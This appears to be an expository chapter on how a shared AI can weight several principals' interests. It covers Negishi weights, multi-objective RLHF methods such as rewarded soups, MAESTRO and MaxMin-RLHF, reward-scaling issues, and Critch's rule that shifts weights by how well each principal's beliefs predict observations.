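Negishi, Stanton and Lang write about markets and climate policy, and none of them proposes an objective for an AI. But Negishi weights would have some advantages for principals who want to share an AI. In a market for private goods, nobody ends up worse off than if they had kept what they own, and nobody has to subsidize anyone else. Nobody gains by making threats, either. Bob's ability to damage Alice's kitchen raised his weight under Nash's rule, but it doesn't affect his Negishi weight because it isn't a good he can sell.

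However, Bob's weight rises with whatever he already owns, including anything he got by threats in the past. If Alice owned both the flour and the butter, Bob would have no income and a weight of zero, and the AI would give him nothing however hungry he was. Principals who think the current distribution of wealth is unfair would have little reason to accept an objective that preserves it.

Ownership may also be unclear. Two firms that build an AI together could count the money, computing power and data each contributes, but the value of the finished system may depend on having all of them. Sharing an AI is attractive partly because one system costs less than two, which is the kind of increasing return that Negishi's proof excludes.

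Negishi weights are also harder to apply to an AI because many of its decisions affect all its principals at once. Stanton notes that Negishi's weighted sum covers individual production and consumption, not public goods. Two states that share a security system, for example, cannot each buy a different amount of protection from it. An AI could still weight each state by the inverse of its marginal utility of income, but it would then choose roughly the option with the highest total monetary value, and one state could lose without being compensated.

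The principals must also decide when to calculate the weights. Negishi gave each party a single weight, but RICE recalculates the weights for every period so that transfers never look worthwhile. Lang cites work by Francis Dennig, Johannes Emmerling, David Anthoff and others showing that recalculating the weights distorts saving and makes the outcome inefficient.

Recalculating the weights can hurt everyone. Suppose, for example, that each year either Alice or Bob harvests three sacks of flour and the other harvests one, with equal chances, and that each values $x$ sacks at $\ln x$. If the AI sets the weights before the harvest, they are equal, and each person always gets two sacks, for a utility of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If it recalculates them after each harvest so that neither person subsidizes the other, each keeps their own crop, for an average utility of $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 3 \approx 0.55$.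 A market that opened before the harvest would also give each person two sacks, because Alice and Bob would insure each other, provided that they agreed on the odds.

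## Weighted objectives in trained AI models

Bargaining, coalitions or a market can give the principals a set of weights, but developers then have to get an AI to act on them. For language models, they usually do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. An algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well.

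Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's comparisons into one reward model. As *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) points out, a group's influence then grows with its share of the data, so groups get weights that nobody chose. The result can also be unstable. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example with three kinds of people, each preferring a different answer. When the three are almost equally common, the policy with the highest learned reward always gives the same answer, and a tiny change in the groups' shares can switch it to a different one.

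To apply weights of their own choosing, developers train a separate reward model for each group, or for each goal, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, they then maximize the average of

$$\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

minus a penalty, which is $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model has drifted from its original behaviour. Some developers use preference optimization instead, which directly raises the probability of the better answer in each pair. The weights then determine which answer counts as better.

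Most experiments combine goals rather than groups. The mathematics is the same, although a goal, unlike a principal, can't walk away from the agreement.

### From weights to a model

The simplest method is to fix the weights, train a model on the weighted reward, and train a new one whenever the weights change. This suits principals who settle their weights once, but comparing several compromises first takes a lot of compute because each needs its own training run.

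*Rewarded soups* (2023) introduced a cheaper method. Developers train one model per goal, all from the same starting point, and then average the models' parameters:

$$\theta(w) = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i.$$

Changing the priority weights only requires averaging the models' parameters again. The averaged model has not been trained on the weighted reward, so the method assumes that averaging parameters produces a good compromise in behaviour. A later version, Bone Soups, trains the original models on mixtures of goals instead of single goals. Another method keeps the models separate and averages their probabilities for each next word, which requires running all of them at once.

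A single model can also take the weights as an input. *Panacea* (2024) built them into small added layers of the network. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, write them into the prompt. Their method, MAESTRO, repeats four steps:

1. Draw a set of weights at random and put it in the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful".
2. Generate an answer, score it with each reward model, and combine the scores using those weights.
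3. Adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.
4. Shift the random draws towards the weights that the model currently serves worst.

Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with five other methods, using LLaMA-2-7B and up to three goals. They trained for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related prompts, and tested eleven ways of weighting the two goals. The table shows the resources needed to train with four of the methods.

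| Method | Models trained | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| One model per set of weights | 11 | 101.9 |
| Averaged parameters (rewarded soups) | 2 | 18.5 |
| Weights in added layers (Panacea) | 1 | 20.4 |
| Weights in the prompt (MAESTRO) | 1 | 9.0 |

Changing the weights visibly changed the MAESTRO model's answers. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, it listed some if all the weight was on helpfulness, added advice about licences and local laws if the weights were equal, and refused to answer if all the weight was on harmlessness. Training was necessary, since the original model's answers barely changed when Lee and colleagues gave it prompts with different weights. The answers of a model trained with MAESTRO covered a range four to five times as wide, even on a pair of goals it had not seen in training.

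The training in *One Model for All* (2026) also keeps the model's rewards close to the weights, so a weight of 0.8 is partly a target for how much reward to deliver. Such a weight is no longer a priority weight in the sense of Harsanyi's theorem, and principals who had bargained over priority weights would get something different from what they agreed to.

### Objectives other than the sum

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) replaces the sum with the average reward of the worst-off group. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) studies a separate reward for each party and a shared policy that maximizes utilitarian, Nash or egalitarian welfare. Later work extends both ideas. *Projection Optimization* (2025) uses a family of formulas that favour balanced results, and *GTAlign* (2025) trains on the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the model's. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies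 welfare functions earlier, when choosing whose feedback to collect.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025, University of California, Irvine) reports the most direct tests with real groups. The researchers treated each country in a Pew survey as a group. The model, Gemma-2B, predicted how people would answer 2,554 multiple-choice questions, and each country's reward depended on how close the prediction came to its citizens' answers. A central server combined the rewards without seeing any country's data.

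The follow-up, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, used three models with up to 3 billion parameters and added a survey of demographic groups within one country. It compared a plain average, the lowest group's reward, and weights that adapt during training. The adaptive method keeps a running score $h_g$ between 0 and 1 for how well the model has served each group, and sets

$$w_g \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{1-h_g}{0.1}\right).$$

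If one group's score is 0.8 and another's is 0.7, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73. The weights feed into a formula that behaves roughly like a weighted sum. When the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the method uses a plain average instead.

Adaptive weights improved the worst-off group's result by up to 28% compared with plain averaging. In most configurations, they also gave a better overall result than training on the lowest reward alone. But the "citizens' answers" in both studies were another model's predictions of the survey results, so errors in those predictions would affect both the rewards and the final scores.

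Srewa and colleagues took the lowest reward separately for each question, whereas *MaxMin-RLHF* averages each group's reward over all prompts before taking the lowest. This matters when groups could take turns. With the cake that crumbles when cut, an AI that maximizes the lower average would let Alice and Bob take turns, for an average of 15 each, but an AI that maximizes the lower utility each week would cut every cake and give them 12 each.

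### Does behaviour move smoothly with the weights?

In the original cake example, the robot halved the cake at any weight for Alice between one third and two thirds, then suddenly gave her all of it. The drift penalty in RLHF smooths out such jumps. For a single prompt, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, give the exact solution. The probability of an answer $y$ is proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i r_i(y)\right),$$

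where $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability before training. Suppose the robot's three options were equally likely before training and $\beta = 2$.

| Alice's weight | Choice without the penalty | Chance that Alice gets the whole cake, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Half each | 7% |
| 0.6 | Half each | 27% |
| 0.7 | All to Alice | 62% |
| 0.8 | All to Alice | 88% |
| 0.9 | All to Alice | 97% |

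The change is now gradual but far from even. Moving Alice's weight from 0.6 to 0.7 affects her chances about four times as much as moving it from 0.8 to 0.9.

Jiang and colleagues found the same unevenness in a real model. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to summarize Reddit posts, using six evenly spaced weightings of two rewards, one for quality and one for faithfulness to the post. The largest distance between neighbouring models' rewards was 5.9 times the smallest. When they instead averaged the parameters of two models, the largest distance was 161 times the smallest.

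Their own method, SURF, repeatedly measures these gaps and adjusts the weights to even them out. It reduced the ratio to 2.9, though this figure varied a lot between test batches of 64 prompts. SURF's models also covered more of the reward space, scoring 4.03 on a measure of coverage, compared with 3.76 for evenly spaced weights and 0.75 for averaged parameters.

Averaging worked much better for Lee and colleagues, who found that Bone Soups roughly matched MAESTRO on humour and helpfulness. Jiang and colleagues suggest that their poor result may be due to their smaller model and limited training. In either case, a weight of 0.5 may be far from the middle of the frontier. Principals would do better to examine the model's behaviour at several weights than to bargain over the numbers alone.

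### Which parts of the frontier does training miss?

*Panacea* proves that weighted sums can reach the whole frontier, while *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) states that fixed weights provably miss parts of it. The two claims are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what the model can do. A language model samples its answers from a distribution, so in principle it can fill dents in the frontier by mixing policies, as the robot did by tossing a coin. *Panacea* assumes that the network can represent any such mixture. If it can't, the frontier may have dents that no weights reach, and *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that this can happen even in a simple two-layer network.

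The experiments in *Dynamic Reward Weighting* do not show that such dents are common in language models. Changing the weights during training produced models that were better all round than those trained with fixed weights. No model can be better all round than one that maximizes a weighted sum with positive weights, so the fixed-weight training must not have reached that maximum. The same applies to the separately trained models that MAESTRO matched or beat.

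Lee and colleagues provide clearer evidence about missing regions of the frontier. They trained single models on weights drawn from three fixed distributions. Drawing mostly near-equal weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, it collapsed the frontier into a narrow region, and drawing more extreme weights recovered much of the rest. The missing compromises were therefore achievable, but the model had trained too little on the relevant weights. MAESTRO, which doesn't require guessing the right distribution in advance, matched or beat all three distributions on both pairs of objectives.

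Outside language models, *GraphAllocBench* (2026) attributes missed regions of the frontier to dents in its shape, rewards that a model rarely earns, and training that settles on a mediocre solution. All three could also occur in language models. But nobody knows a language model's true frontier, so researchers can compare methods only with one another. Jiang and colleagues left out a standard measure of distance from the frontier because they lacked the computing power to map the frontier densely enough.

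### How reward scales distort the weights

Reward models have arbitrary units, just as utilities do. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports a case with two rewards, one between 0 and 1 and the other on a scale that depends on the model's vocabulary. When training added the rewards before rescaling the total, the second had about ten times as much influence on the model as the first.

One remedy is to rescale each reward before combining them. GRPO, a popular training algorithm, has the model write several answers to each prompt, then measures how many standard deviations each answer's total reward is from the group's average. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to each reward separately, then takes the weighted sum.

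Dividing each principal's rewards by their standard deviation on each prompt changes what the weights mean. Suppose that on one prompt, Alice's rewards for the sampled answers have a standard deviation of 2 and Bob's have a standard deviation of 0.5. With equal weights after rescaling, one unit of Bob's original reward counts four times as much as one unit of Alice's. This is right if the units were arbitrary, but if Alice's rewards vary more because she cares more about this prompt, rescaling discards that information.

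The standard deviations also depend on the answers the model gives, so the effective weights change from prompt to prompt and as training proceeds. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) makes this objection in a control problem whose costs already share a common scale. Combining those costs before rescaling preserves the intended weights, while rescaling each cost separately changes them whenever the costs' spreads differ. Neither procedure is right in general, so the principals have to decide whose units to trust, as they did when choosing what "equal weights" meant, and the training code should follow that decision.

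Even with rescaling, changing a weight may barely change the model's behavior. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, changed by at most 1.3 percentage points under either algorithm. It clearly rose only at 0.25.

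Liu and colleagues attribute this to writing short answers being much easier to learn than solving the problems. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct had a stronger effect. With separate rescaling and a length weight of 1, this change raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. With this change, lowering the weight had a steadier effect.

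The weights may have been working better than this suggests. The new model gained 4.6 points of accuracy and lost 12.1 points of compliance with the length limit, so its weighted sum is higher only if the length weight is below $4.6/12.1 \approx 0.38$. An AI maximizing that sum would therefore keep its answers short at weights of 0.75 and 0.5 and change at 0.25, much as the original model did. This can be only part of the explanation, because the same calculation for ordinary GRPO gives a threshold of 0.11, which is below any weight tested. Still, a model that behaves the same after the weights change may be at a corner of the frontier, like the robot that halves the cake at both 0.45 and 0.55.

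The other welfare functions also have scale problems. Changing the units of one party's reward doesn't affect which policy maximizes the product of rewards, but moving that reward's zero point does. An objective based on the worst-off group depends on both the units and the zero point. If one group's reward model gives low scores to everything, that group always looks worst off and the AI ignores everyone else. *MPO* (2025) therefore puts all the rewards on a shared scale between 0 and 1, which makes the comparison possible but doesn't show that groups with equal scores are equally satisfied.

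### Beliefs and evidence

None of these systems represents the groups' differing beliefs. A reward model records which answers a group prefers, but not whether the preference comes from the group's values or its predictions. Suppose two firms share a security system, and one favours email filters because it thinks the next attack will probably come by email. Its reward model would give filters a high score, but the system would not record the prediction, so the firm's weight would stay the same even if the attack came by another route.

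Some of the weights do change, but for reasons other than how well a principal's beliefs fit the observations. Srewa and colleagues give more weight to groups that the model has served badly. Dynamic reward weighting changes the weights during training to reach more of the frontier, and MAESTRO changes only which weights the model trains on. Desai, Critch and Russell did test weights that shift towards the principal whose beliefs fit the observations better, but they used a small grid world, not a language model.

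## Why weights must shift when principals hold different beliefs

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the colour of the cake. Alice is 90% sure it will be red, Bob is 90% sure it will be green, and neither cares about the colour for its own sake. Halving the cake still gives each a utility of 20. Critch and Russell compare this with a policy that gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects $0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 0 = 27$ from this policy, and Bob, judging by his own probabilities, also expects 27. If they choose a policy before they see the cake, both will prefer this one to an even split.

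### A bet on the colour

The policy amounts to a bet on the colour. A robot that belonged to Alice alone or Bob alone could ignore the colour, which matters to their shared robot only because they disagree about it. The economists Pratt and Zeckhauser point out that risk-averse people who agree on all the probabilities cannot find a bet that benefits them both. Alice and Bob are risk-averse about cake, so neither wants to toss a coin for all of it, which would be worth 15 to each. The bet on the colour appeals to both because each thinks the odds are favourable. Their utilities will add up to 30 whatever the colour, so they cannot both be right to expect 27.

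A smaller disagreement may change nothing. If Alice were 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, each would value the bet at only $0.6 \times 30 = 18$, so they would do better to halve the cake. When the two are equally confident, the bet beats an even split only if each is more than two thirds sure.

With the original 90% beliefs, the robot has three options for each colour, so it has nine deterministic policies. The table shows six of them.

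| If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| All to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 |
| All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| Half each | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Half each | Half each | 20 | 20 |

The first five are the corners of the frontier. Halving every cake was a corner when the colour didn't matter, but it is now well inside the frontier.

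### Why fixed weights cannot settle the bet

A robot with fixed weights looks at the cake, works out what each option is worth to Alice and to Bob, and picks the one with the highest weighted sum. Seeing the colour doesn't change the utilities of the three options, so the robot chooses the same option for a red cake as for a green one, unless two options tie. Critch and Russell check every possible weight.

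| Alice's fixed weight | The robot's choice | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 1/3 | Half each or all to Bob | At most 20 | 20 to 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Half each | 20 | 20 |
| 2/3 | Half each or all to Alice | 20 to 30 | At most 20 |
| Above 2/3 | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

In every row, at least one of Alice and Bob expects less than 27. Where options tie, the robot could use the colour to choose between them. At a weight of one third, for example, it could halve a red cake and give Bob a green one. That policy is on the frontier, but it is worth only 18 to Alice, and no other way of breaking the tie gives her more than 20.

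This is consistent with the supporting-line argument, which holds whether or not the principals share beliefs. Before the robot sees the cake, the bet maximizes a weighted sum of the two expected utilities for any weight on Alice between 2/11 and 9/11. With equal weights, the bet scores 27 and halving every cake scores 20. The problem arises when the robot applies the same weights again after seeing the cake.

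### The hidden coin

The robot needs a rule it can follow after each observation that still gives the best result as judged at the outset. Critch finds one by turning the two-principal problem into a problem for a single decision-maker.

Imagine that before anything else happens, someone tosses a hidden coin, which lands on A with probability $w_A$ and on B with probability $w_B$. If it lands on A, the world works as Alice believes and the robot's payoff is Alice's utility. If it lands on B, the world works as Bob believes and the payoff is Bob's utility. The robot never sees the coin. Its expected payoff from a policy $\pi$ is

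$$w_A E_A[U_A;\pi] + w_B E_B[U_B;\pi],$$

where $E_A$ is an expectation under Alice's prior and $E_B$ is an expectation under Bob's. This is the weighted sum that a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes. Finding such a policy for Alice and Bob is therefore the same task as finding the best policy for a robot that is unsure how the coin landed.

That task is a standard one. By Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, the best policy takes the best action after every history, assuming that the robot will go on to do the same at every later step. To compare actions, the robot has to work out how the coin probably landed, and its observations are evidence about that. Let $h$ be the history so far, and let $L_A(h)$ be Alice's likelihood, the probability that her prior gave to the robot's observations, taking the robot's own actions as given. Bayes' rule then puts the probability of A at

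$$\frac{w_A L_A(h)}{w_A L_A(h) + w_B L_B(h)}.$$

The robot multiplies Alice's expected utility by this probability and Bob's by the probability of B, and adds the two. The denominator is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice. The robot should therefore pick the action $a$ that maximizes

$$w_A L_A(h)\,E_A[U_A \mid h, a] + w_B L_B(h)\,E_B[U_B \mid h, a].$$

A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some initial weights, it maximizes this expression after every history. This is the main theorem of Critch's paper, of Critch and Russell's, and of the later paper by Desai and colleagues. If a weight is zero, "Pareto-optimal" must mean weakly Pareto-optimal, as it did for fixed weights. The result extends to any number of principals.

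If the weights in the cake example start out equal and the robot sees red, Alice's share of the total weight becomes the probability she had assigned to red.

| Confidence of each principal | Alice's weight after red | Total, all to Alice | Total, half each | Total, all to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 18 | 20 | 12 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 27 | 20 | 3 |

With 60% confidence, the weight does move, but 0.6 is still within the range in which the robot halves the cake.

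Even so, beliefs can matter when Alice is 60% confident that the cake will be red and Bob is 60% confident that it will be green. Suppose Alice starts with a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5. A red cake raises her weight to 0.69, which is above the two-thirds threshold, so she gets the whole cake. A green cake lowers it to 0.5, so they share. Alice expects a value of 26 from this policy, and Bob expects 12. If the robot ignored the colour, it could give Alice 26 only through a lottery that left Bob with 8.

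Small disagreements can also add up. If the robot divides a cake every day and both principals think each day's colour is independent of the last, two red cakes in a row raise Alice's weight from 0.5 to 0.69. She gets half of the first cake and all of the second.

### What the rule changes

Harsanyi's rule uses one set of probabilities and fixed weights. Under the new rule, the robot calculates each principal's expected utility from that principal's own beliefs, updated on what the robot has observed. It also multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that the principal's beliefs gave to those observations.

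If a robot averages the principals' beliefs and then applies Harsanyi's rule, it can pass up a bet that they all prefer. For the cake, averaging gives even odds of red and green, and a robot with equal weights then halves the cake whatever its colour. Alice and Bob get 20 each, although both would have preferred the bet.

In some cases, though, the new rule amounts to averaging. Suppose the two firms that share a security system disagree about how likely an attack is to come by email. Firm A puts the chance at 70% and firm B at 20%. The system can guard either their email or their servers, and stopping an attack is worth 10 to each firm. With equal weights, guarding the email scores $0.5 \times 7 + 0.5 \times 2 = 4.5$ and guarding the servers scores 5.5, so the system guards the servers. If an attack then comes by email, firm A's weight rises to 0.78. For the next attack, guarding the email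 scores 5.9 and guarding the servers 4.1, so the system switches. Because both firms want the same thing, the system is just averaging their forecasts and giving more weight to the better forecaster.

In the cake example, the same number measures both how much the robot relies on Alice's predictions and how much weight it gives to her getting any cake. Critch finds this a little counterintuitive, but it follows from Pareto optimality. If the robot relied more on Alice's predictions without giving her wishes more weight, it would leave out a bet that both principals wanted. A Pareto-optimal policy settles bets on the robot's observations until it can settle no further bet that both principals would accept.

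How far the weights shift depends on how confident each principal is. In one of Critch's examples, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. If both weights start at 0.5, Alice's rises to 0.82 if the Horsemen appear and falls to 0.11 if they don't. Based on their own probabilities, Alice and Bob each expect their own weight to be about 0.75 on average.

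The ratio of the two likelihoods determines how the weights shift. If Alice and Bob each thought a blue cake was 1% likely, and the cake turns out to be blue, the weights don't change. If both thought it impossible, both likelihoods are zero, so every action scores zero and the robot can do anything without violating the theorem.

Harsanyi's case follows when the principals have the same beliefs. They then assign the same probability to everything the robot observes, so $L_A$ and $L_B$ cancel and the weights never change. The weights also stay fixed when the principals disagree about other things, as long as they agree about what the robot will observe. For example, Alice and Bob might disagree about whether cake is bad for them in the long run, which the robot will never find out. The robot would use Alice's view to judge what is good for Alice and Bob's to judge what is good for Bob, but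 their weights would not change.

Critch also considers a stranger interpretation, in which the hidden coin determines which utility function is right to pursue, and the robot gradually learns from the world what it ought to want. Critch calls the coin a fiction and acknowledges that many people think mixing facts and values like this is a mistake. Still, a person who weighed several outlooks in this way might experience the shifts in weight as finding answers to moral questions.

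### What the theorem assumes

The proof is short, but the setting is demanding:

1. **Known priors.** The principals know one another's priors and the policy they are choosing.
2. **Persistent disagreement.** They have already taken one another's views into account and still disagree.
3. **Full memory.** The AI can base its actions on everything it has seen and done.
4. **Commitment.** The principals keep to the policy after the observations come in.
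5. **A common description of the task.** They agree on which actions the AI can take, which observations it can make and how many steps there will be.

Persistent disagreement is hard to guarantee. Suppose Bob has seen the bakery's order book. His confidence that the cake is green is then evidence about its color, and Alice should revise her view before she bets against him. Critch suggests that she might give up some weight in exchange for his information, but leaves open how they would arrange the trade. Each could state what they would believe given any belief the other might hold, and they could then look for a pair of beliefs consistent with both statements. If there are several such pairs, they would need a way to choose one.

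Knowing the priors may be just as difficult. The theorem requires a probability for every sequence of observations the AI might make, and few people could supply these probabilities even if they had no reason to misstate them. Critch expects a machine would have to learn the principals' beliefs and utilities instead of being told them.

Full memory matters because the likelihoods depend on everything since the start. An AI that forgot an early red cake would give Alice too little weight from then on. In many problems, however, the AI doesn't have to store the whole record. If utilities add up over time, it can keep a running likelihood for each principal and that principal's current beliefs about the state of the world.

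The bet's weakest point is that it requires the principals to stay committed after they learn the outcome. Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob expects nothing from the policy and would like to return to an even split. Critch and Russell say their approach could make negotiations more successful, provided the principals remain willing to uphold the contract after the AI has settled its implicit bets. They leave for future work the case where principals keep some control over the system after creating it.

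The theorem doesn't determine the initial weights either. Principals still have to choose them by bargaining or in some other way, and the bets affect what they are bargaining over. In the cake example, with a fallback of zero for both principals, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both halve the cake when betting isn't an option and select the bet when it is.

### Older results on sharing risk

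Economists had a version of this rule for a single observation decades earlier. It grew out of work on insurance companies that share their risks. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, found that such companies will not in general reach a Pareto-optimal result by trading at given prices, and would have to negotiate. Wilson (1968), in *The theory of syndicates*, studied groups that make a joint decision under uncertainty and share the payoff, and allowed the members to have different beliefs. If member $i$ has weight $w_i$, gives state $s$ a probability of $p_i(s)$ and receives $c_i(s)$ in that state, then efficient sharing requires

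$$w_i\,p_i(s)\,u_i'(c_i(s))$$

to be the same for every member who receives something, where $u_i'$ is the extra utility from a little more. Gollier (2003), in *Who should we believe*, derives this condition from what he calls a "cake-sharing problem", in which the group multiplies each member's utility by a weight and by that member's probability of the state. If the state is the colour of an actual cake, this gives the same division as Critch's rule.

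The condition also explains why a 60% disagreement had no effect at equal weights in the original example, where the frontier had a sharp corner at the even split. If the robot can cut the cake anywhere, and utility is smooth, any disagreement about the colour changes the division. Suppose Alice and Bob each value a share $x$ at $\ln x$ and start with equal weights. Alice's share of a red cake then equals her new weight, so she gets 60% of it if each is 60% confident and 90% if each is 90% confident. If they value a share at $\sqrt{x}$ instead, they are less risk-averse and bet more on the same disagreement, so Alice gets 69% and 99%.

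Wilson also asked when such a group behaves like one person with a single utility function and a single set of beliefs. *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1981) gives an example in which two members with logarithmic utilities act together like one person whose beliefs are the average of theirs. If one member has a square-root utility instead, no single set of beliefs can describe the group.

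A group whose members hold different beliefs behaves like an individual if, in each state, every member's share rises linearly with the total payoff. Wilson had concluded that this linear sharing is always necessary, but Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) corrected this in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*. Their earlier paper gives a counterexample with three members. Linear sharing is necessary if the group must behave like an individual whatever its members believe.

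The hidden coin turns any group into a single decision-maker, but the coin affects both how the world works and what the robot is trying to achieve. That is consistent with these results, because Wilson was looking for an individual whose utility function stays the same in every state. Most groups have no such equivalent, so principals with different beliefs generally can't replace the shifting weights with one agreed forecast and one agreed goal.

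Gollier adds that a member's influence on the group's effective beliefs depends on how much of the risk that member bears. Suppose Alice thinks one state is 1% more likely than another, while everyone else considers the two equally likely. If she bears 30% of the group's risk, the group should act as if that state were 0.3% more likely. If the others insured her fully, her belief would not affect the group's.

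Neither Critch and Russell nor Desai and colleagues cite Borch or Wilson. Wilson's *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (1967) had already worked out a sequential policy for a syndicate in a special case. The AI papers add a general rule for a machine that acts many times, whose actions affect what happens next, and whose principals may care about the whole course of events. The papers make only modest claims for the mathematics, which uses only basic facts about convexity and linear algebra.

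### The rule in a grid world

Desai and colleagues tested the rule in FrozenLake, a simulated grid of icy squares on which an agent can move north, south, east or west. The two principals, again called Alice and Bob, want the agent to reach different squares. Alice believes that every move works as intended, while Bob believes that on each move the agent has a 0.2 probability of slipping to a neighbouring square it wasn't aiming for.

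The agent's best move depends on where it is and on the current weights. Desai and colleagues computed a policy with point-based value iteration, which solves this kind of problem at a sample of possible beliefs, here 331. They then ran the policy in a world without slips and in one with them.

In the world without slips, the agent first headed for Bob's goal in the top right corner. After eight clean moves, it turned and went to Alice's. Alice had given each clean move a probability of 1 and Bob had given it 0.8, so eight of them multiplied her weight relative to his by $1/0.8^8$, or about 6. The table shows how this would change a weight that started at 0.5.

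| Observations so far | Alice's weight |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| 2 clean moves | 0.61 |
| 4 clean moves | 0.71 |
| 8 clean moves | 0.86 |
| 12 clean moves | 0.94 |
| Any slip | 0 |

In the world with slips, the agent slipped on its first move. Alice had considered this impossible, so her likelihood fell to zero and the agent went to Bob's goal. No later observation could have restored her weight, because each update would have multiplied zero.

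Her certainty was a serious mistake. If she had allowed a 1% chance of slipping on each move, a slip at the start would have cut her weight from 0.5 to about 0.05, and 14 clean moves would have brought it back to about 0.5. Principals who agree to such a rule would be wise to give every possible observation a nonzero probability.

A principal who expects little more from the machine may be tempted to stop cooperating, so Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal would expect at each point along the two routes. At each point, they ran 100 simulations in a world that worked as that principal believed, and averaged the principal's reward. Bob's expected reward held up until the agent turned, and then fell sharply. He still had some hope by his own beliefs, because a single slip before the agent arrived would have cut Alice's weight to zero. Alice had no such hope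 after the first slip.

The experiment confirms that a program can follow the rule and that the weights then move as the theorem predicts. It doesn't show whether people would accept such an agreement, and it covers only one small grid and two principals with very simple beliefs.

Anonymous reviewers of the paper by Desai and colleagues had similar doubts. One called the work "conceptually genius" but thought its heavy assumptions greatly reduced its practical value, since principals may be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough. Another noted that people often have only imprecise probabilities, and objected to the term "reinforcement learning" because the agent calculates its policy from models it already has rather than learning it from rewards. All three asked for more in the paper itself, such as richer experiments or the proof of the main theorem, which the published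 version includes.

One reviewer also doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, because they often prefer a fair outcome to an efficient one that favours somebody else. In the cake example, this objection applies mainly after the bet is settled, because the bet treats Alice and Bob alike when they sign it but leaves one of them with nothing. If they dislike that result for its own sake, their utilities can reflect it. Suppose each would lose $k$ units of utility whenever either went without cake. The bet would then be worth $27 - k$ to each. If $k$ was more than 7, they would both prefer to halve the cake, so the bet would no longer be Pareto optimal, although the theorem would still hold.

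The first of the three papers left six problems open. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Critch was a research fellow, also lists them in its announcement *New paper*. The first three are trading information, learning the principals' beliefs and utilities, and giving the principals reasons to be honest. The fourth is making sure that everyone does at least as well as their fallback. A related problem is how to reach a particular point on the frontier when several policies tie for the highest weighted sum. Critch suggests changing the utilities very slightly so that the frontier becomes curved and the ties disappear. The last and hardest problem concerns an AI that is part of the world it reasons about, for instance because others can copy or simulate it. The 2018 paper added the experiment but solved none of the six, and little work between then and 2026 seems to have extended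 the theorem itself.

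## Which principals keep their weight in the long run

In the grid world, eight clean moves multiplied Alice's weight relative to Bob's by about 6. An AI that serves its principals for years will make thousands of observations, so even a small difference in accuracy can leave one principal with almost all the weight.

### The cost of a wrong belief

Suppose an AI watches a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. One of its principals knows this, while another is fixed on 50% and never changes her mind. Each head multiplies the first principal's likelihood by 0.6 and the second's by 0.5, so the first gains a factor of 1.2. Each tail costs him a factor of 0.8. On average, the logarithm of the ratio between them rises with each flip by

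$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.0201.$$

This is the **relative entropy** of the second principal's belief. In general, if outcome $s$ has a true probability of $q_s$ and a principal gives it $p_s$, the relative entropy is

$$I = \sum_s q_s \ln\frac{q_s}{p_s}.$$

It measures how much log-likelihood the principal loses per observation, on average, compared with someone who knows the true probabilities. It is zero only if the principal's probabilities are correct.

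The table shows how far four principals would fall behind the one who knows the rate if the coin landed heads exactly 60% of the time.

| Belief | Behind after 100 flips | Behind after 10,000 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed on 50% | 7.5 to 1 | $e^{201}$ to 1 |
| Fixed on 59% | 1.02 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| Starts with every rate equally likely, and learns | 8 to 1 | 81 to 1 |
| Starts with even odds on 50% and 60%, and learns | 1.8 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

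If the weights started equal, the principal fixed on 50% would have a weight of 0.12 after 100 flips and practically zero after 10,000. A principal whose estimate is off by one percentage point loses weight about a hundredth as fast as one whose estimate is off by ten points.

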